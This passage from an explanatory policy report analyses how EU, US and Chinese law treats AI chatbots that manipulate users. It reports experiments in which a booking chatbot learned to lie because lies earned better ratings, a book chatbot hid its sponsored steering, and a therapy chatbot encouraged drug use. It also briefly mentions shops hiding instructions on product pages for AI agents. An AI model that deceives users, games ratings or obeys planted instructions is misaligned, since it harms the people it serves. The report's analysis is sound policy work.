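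A company may deal with a risk without mentioning it, so these figures don't show how many companies protect their customers. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a measure was meant to reduce.

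## What do laws forbid, and what new rules are proposed?

A company can drop its own rules on manipulation, but it has to obey the law. In the European Union (EU), a shopping chatbot that hides its sponsors probably breaks consumer law. It may still fall outside the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because that ban covers only significant harm. American states and China have written rules mainly for chatbots that act as friends or partners.

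### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI systems if a case meets four conditions:

- The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or has that objective.
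- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, along with manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

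Lawyers and researchers already read parts of the ban differently. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes the ban as targeting AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, which is close to the hidden-influence account of manipulation. But the Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice and still cannot resist, so the guilt trip from Anna's pension assistant could fall under the ban if it did enough harm.

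It is less clear whether the ban requires intent. According to FPF, it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from a European research centre, objects that the Act's focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation leaves important gaps. The wording gives some support to both readings, because the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative but the distortion of behaviour need only be an effect. The simulated booking chatbot, for example, learned to lie because lies earned better ratings. The ban could cover such a system on FPF's reading, but on CETEP's a company might escape it by showing that no one had planned the lies.

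### Would the ban cover a chatbot that secretly sells books?

In the book experiment, one chatbot was told to promote sponsored titles and hide that it was doing so. A real shop that used such a chatbot would probably meet the first condition, since concealing a sales motive is a deceptive technique. It would also distort behaviour, since 407 of every 1,000 shoppers chose a sponsored book with that chatbot, compared with 268 when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

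The third condition is arguable. Few shoppers noticed any bias, and the chatbot's one-sided descriptions made it hard to compare the books fairly. The shop could reply that customers saw all the recommended books and were free to read about them elsewhere.

It is also hard to show that the chatbot changed any particular person's decision. Of every 1,000 shoppers, 407 chose a sponsored book, and if the persuasion put nobody off, 268 of those 407 (about 66%) would have chosen one anyway. A court considering one customer would therefore conclude that she had probably not been steered. With the chatbot that persuaded people without hiding it, the figure is 268 out of 612, or about 44%, so the court would find it easier to blame the more open system. The Act avoids some of this difficulty by covering the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, and 139 extra sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers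 is good evidence of an effect on a group.

The case would probably fail because customers did not suffer significant harm, however deceptive the chatbot was. The books were cheap, the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest, and a customer would only have ended up with a slightly less suitable novel.

The same instructions could break the law if the product were a pension, because the £36,000 that higher fees could cost Anna is plainly significant. A chatbot that costs a million people £1 each falls between these cases. A regulator could argue that the group has suffered significant harm, and the preamble mentions harms that build up over time, but the courts have not yet decided how far that argument goes.

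A high threshold is reasonable for a ban with such large fines, because it stops regulators from treating every pushy advertisement as a prohibited use of AI. But it also means the ban mostly ignores process harm.

CETEP proposes a broader definition of manipulation that includes personalised and cumulative influence, as well as "careless influence" that ignores whether people get reasons, as in Klenk's account. This would cover a feed or chatbot that changes people's views gradually, even if no single reply is manipulative. It would also cover much ordinary advertising, such as perfume commercials, which rarely give people a reason to buy the product. The proposal seems workable only if lawmakers keep a harm threshold or attach much lighter penalties to the broader offence.

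### Users who are easier to exploit

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that takes advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. Regulators must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but they don't have to identify a deceptive technique or show that the system impaired an informed decision. A chatbot that openly pressed expensive loans on people in severe debt could therefore break this rule.

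The categories leave gaps. CFG points out that rules built around fixed groups are less likely to protect people who become vulnerable because they are isolated, in crisis or going through a major change. A companion chatbot might easily exploit a recently widowed man whose age, health and finances are all unremarkable. In the simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use only in users whose background suggested they would welcome it. Whether Article 5(1)(b) covered a real case like that might depend on whether a court treated addiction as a disability.

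### Disclosure duties and powerful models

The Act does not prohibit most AI systems that influence people, and relies largely on disclosure to regulate them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must disclose that AI made them. Providers of systems that generate text or media must also mark the output in a way that software can detect, though an amendment gave them until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market.

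These duties can help people recognise a fake video, but they offer little protection against a persuasive chatbot. In the British experiment on labels, only revealing the chatbot's instructions and aim reduced its influence. Article 50 does not require providers to disclose a chatbot's aim or who pays for its recommendations.

The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, the Commission has been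 able to fine developers who breach their duties under the Act.

CETEP criticizes the Code for concentrating mitigation on false or misleading outputs. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation is broader, so it at least covers a model that persuades with selected truths. But because the Code focuses on large populations and powerful people, it would do little about an assistant that steered a few thousand customers to one pension fund.

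### Deceptive platforms and hidden advertising

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs social networks, marketplaces and other online platforms. Article 25 forbids them from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will want).

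A choice of feed is useful only if the platform keeps it in place. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another one, and Meta said it would appeal. Article 38 also does not require platforms to help users unfollow accounts that a profiled feed led them to follow.

The Commission has begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for selling blue check marks in a way that deceived users. The marks had once shown that X had verified an account. In February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of addictive design in preliminary findings, which the company can still answer. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* describes the TikTok case as the first time regulators had applied the DSA's rules on systemic risk to mental health.

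Article 25 would not help most customers of the bookshop, because it applies only to platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer law, namely the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that directive, a trader misleads customers by not revealing a commercial purpose if the purpose isn't clear from the context and the omission is likely to change an average customer's decision. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payments for a higher position.

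A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books would very probably break these rules, and nobody would have to prove significant harm. The older law therefore protects people better than the AI Act in everyday selling. But a shop could comply with the rules on hidden advertising by adding clear labels, and in the book experiment most of the steering remained even with such labels.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

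On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive and add rules for digital markets. The main change for deceptive interfaces is Article 10, which would ban all traders, not only platforms, from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

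This could cover the labelled book chatbot, since Article 10 does not require significant harm. Much would depend on whether regulators treated the chatbot's wording as part of the interface, and one-sided descriptions as manipulation. A list of ten banned designs would leave less room for argument. According to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it includes preselected options, difficult cancellation processes and false claims about availability.

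The European Commission estimates that manipulative marketing costs EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is roughly €23 each for about 450 million people. Few people would call that a significant loss, so a law that considered only serious individual harm would miss most of the total. The Commission wants the new powers, so its estimate deserves some caution.

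The proposal would also let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and simulated relationships, as A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, notes that the preamble links this rule to AI companions and general chatbots. A user could then keep a companion but turn off its repeated prompts to keep talking. But many people never change their settings, so the default would still determine what most of them experience.

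The proposal would protect vulnerable customers more broadly than the AI Act does. Besides age and disability, it would consider any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement, which could cover the recently widowed man. Its article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data, such as health or religion, but some summaries overstate it. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance reports a ban on personalised advertising based on consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, which goes through the proposal article by article, finds that ban only among the options the Commission considered.

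Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, support giving the Commission the power to add new deceptive designs to the banned list without a new law, and would extend that power to offline practices. The power would help regulators keep up with chatbots, whose sales tactics can change with an update. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether decisions this important should be left to the legislature.

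The proposal was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still had to debate it and could amend it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version entered into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

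### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 banned emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. It also forbade providers from designing services to make users dependent or to replace human contact, and it required them to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave easily.

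The draft's rule against obstructing users who try to leave a conversation would deal directly with companion apps that make people feel guilty for saying goodbye. But the draft also banned content that endangers national security or harms the national interest, and required training material to reflect official values. A government that supervises chatbots to stop them from manipulating people can use the same system to decide which opinions the chatbots may express.

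New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and have measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

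Both state laws mainly protect people from confusion and acute danger, and neither includes a general ban on emotional manipulation. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision. Unless another law forbids it, a companion chatbot in either state can therefore remind a user that it is software and then use emotional appeals to keep her from leaving.

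The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Secret sponsorship in a book chatbot would probably count as deception, so the FTC would not have to show substantial injury.

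In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's largest recent case about manipulative design, which concerned Prime subscriptions rather than chatbots. The FTC claimed that Amazon had enrolled people without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. These orders are a way to gather information and are not accusations of lawbreaking.

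Regulators have so far focused on web pages and feeds, where investigators can record a misleading button or count the steps needed to cancel. The AI Act's manipulation ban has not yet led to a well-known case. Chatbots are harder to investigate because each user gets different replies, and the instructions behind them are usually secret.

### Should AI assistants owe their users loyalty?

Lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, so they may not secretly take money from the other side. Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that technology companies should owe similar duties to people who entrust them with personal information. For an AI assistant, a duty of loyalty would mean putting the user's interests ahead of the operator's when the two conflict.

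Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a limited duty of loyalty for AI agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. When first using an agent, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases, or none. For example, she might let it buy anything under €50 without her confirmation. But if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask her to confirm, whatever she had chosen. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

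The main objection is that people who couldn't afford a subscription would get a more annoying service. Agents paid for by subscriptions could act alone, while agents funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask. A supermarket's own assistant might never be able to reorder groceries by itself, because the supermarket has an interest in every sale. If Anna had to approve 30 products in her weekly order, she would soon confirm them all without looking.

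Supporters can reply that a provider could avoid most interruptions by giving up commissions, that one confirmation could cover a whole basket, and that a "free" agent may cost people more through worse purchases. These are good replies, but they do not show that confirmation protects anyone. An agent that has made rival products sound dull will probably get its confirmation even after disclosing a commission. A stronger duty would also require the agent to compare products fairly. An investigator could test this by checking whether the agent's recommendations changed when the commissions did.

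Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that chose Anna's pension fund. The proposal also does not clearly cover a shop that manipulates the agent instead of the customer, for instance by hiding instructions on a product page. William Fry suggests that coverage depends on whether the law treats the agent's decision as the consumer's own. A loyal agent would also need access to the shops, which the proposal would not require them to give.

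### A right to mental integrity

Some scholars advocate a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning control over one's own thinking, free from unwanted intrusion. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered a company that sells brain-reading headsets to delete a former senator's data. Chatbots influence people through words, without reading their brains, so a right that covered them would have to go considerably further than Chile's protections.

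CFG proposes "cognitive integrity" as a standard for this. Influence is acceptable if people can in principle notice it, judge it against their own goals and contest it, and if the system does not use its knowledge of their weaknesses to bypass deliberation. CFG bases the standard on rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially mental integrity and freedom of thought. Those rights do not bind companies the way ordinary regulations do, so legislators would still have to turn them into specific duties.

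The most serious worry is paternalism. Someone who asks a chatbot to write her love letters may know exactly what she is doing, and a right meant to protect her mind could give officials a reason to overrule her. CFG's standard is less open to this objection than a rule about which choices are healthy, because it concerns how the system influences her and leaves her free to delegate. But deciding what counts as "exploit" still takes judgement. A learner may be grateful to a language tutor that exploits a psychological weakness, such as her pride, to keep her practising.

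The standard is vague, but courts have made vague principles workable before. CFG cites a 1983 German judgment on the census, which derived a right to "informational self-determination" from general constitutional principles and later influenced European data protection law. That right became useful to most people only after legislators wrote detailed rules on what companies may collect and keep.

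Causation would also be hard to prove in a claim for harm, because depression and dependence have many causes and companies can point to the others. A US jury nevertheless found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design in March 2026, though appeals were still pending when CFG described the verdict. CFG proposes that regulators should have to show that a particular feature acts on a known path to harm, rather than that the product caused an illness.

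That seems a reasonable basis for ordering a company to test or change a feature, but it is a weaker basis for compensating one person, because a feature can work as expected in an experiment and still have a tiny effect in ordinary use. CFG also argues that the evidence on social media is inconclusive partly because platforms hold the data needed to settle the question. If so, forcing companies to release the data should come before relaxing the standard of proof.

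### Independent audits

A law that relied on customers' complaints would miss most hidden steering, but auditors with access to a system's instructions could find out in minutes whether it had been told to persuade. With conversation logs, they could also check whether the system behaved as instructed and whether it had picked up a slant in training that wasn't in its instructions.

The DSA already requires annual audits of very large platforms, but the audits have had problems. CETEP cites research that found that auditors used different methods on different platforms, and that a single inspection could not track a recommender system that keeps changing. According to CFG, auditors examine how a platform assessed its risks instead of measuring those risks directly. The DSA also gives approved researchers access to platform data, but CETEP reports that approval is slow and that some platforms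 have delayed or blocked access.

Researchers can sometimes get round this by creating artificial accounts and recording what the platform shows them. CETEP describes a study of TikTok in which accounts posing as minors received highly personalised commercial content that fell outside the legal definition of advertising. The brief calls this an infringement of the DSA, but if the content fell outside that definition, the study found a gap in the law rather than a breach. The finding is still valuable, because a formal compliance check would have missed the gap.

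Companies object that audits are expensive and expose trade secrets. The cost depends heavily on how small an effect the auditor needs to find. The openly persuasive book chatbot raised sponsored choices from about 27% to 61%. A randomised test would need only about 30 shoppers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a rise from 22% to 27% would take nearly 1,200 in each group. Regulators could check many companies cheaply for crude steering and save the large tests for the most widely used assistants.

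The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works, with protection for trade secrets. Protecting them seems manageable, since regulators in other industries handle confidential information.

Privacy is harder to protect because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names may not stop an auditor from recognising someone. Auditors could use logs from test accounts for most purposes and ask for real conversations only when the tests suggested a problem. But some harm appears only with users whom test accounts imitate poorly, and an audit without real conversations would miss it.

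### Limits on persuasion

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor, and has restricted the use of personal data to target them online. The regulation would probably cover a chatbot that a party paid for as part of its campaign, but it may not cover a general assistant that favours one side because of its training, since no sponsor has paid for a message.

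A stricter law might ban AI systems from campaigning or limit how persuasive a model may be. The free-expression objection to such a law is very strong, because people have a right to make and hear political arguments, and a campaigner who uses AI to write a better case is still exercising that right. Governments would also have an interest in applying the limit selectively, and could call their opponents' chatbots manipulative and their own informative. A cap on persuasiveness would restrict the dialogues that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories as much as those that strengthened it.

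CFG replies to a similar objection about social media by arguing that disputes over free speech draw attention away from design. Regulators can limit autoplay or the way a feed amplifies posts without deciding which opinions people may express. This approach works well for feeds but less well for chatbots, which influence people mostly through their words. For example, a rule against dull descriptions of rival products regulates speech, even if its purpose is fair dealing.

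Requiring a chatbot to disclose who is paying for it and what it is designed to achieve restricts much less speech than a ban. Judging by the experiments on warnings, disclosure would probably work better in politics than in shopping. Lawmakers have more freedom to regulate selling than politics. American courts, for example, give commercial speech less protection than political speech, and give misleading advertisements none. So there is a good case for requiring disclosure from political chatbots and going further with commercial ones. A law could forbid assistants that claim to give impartial advice from describing products less favourably because their makers have not paid.
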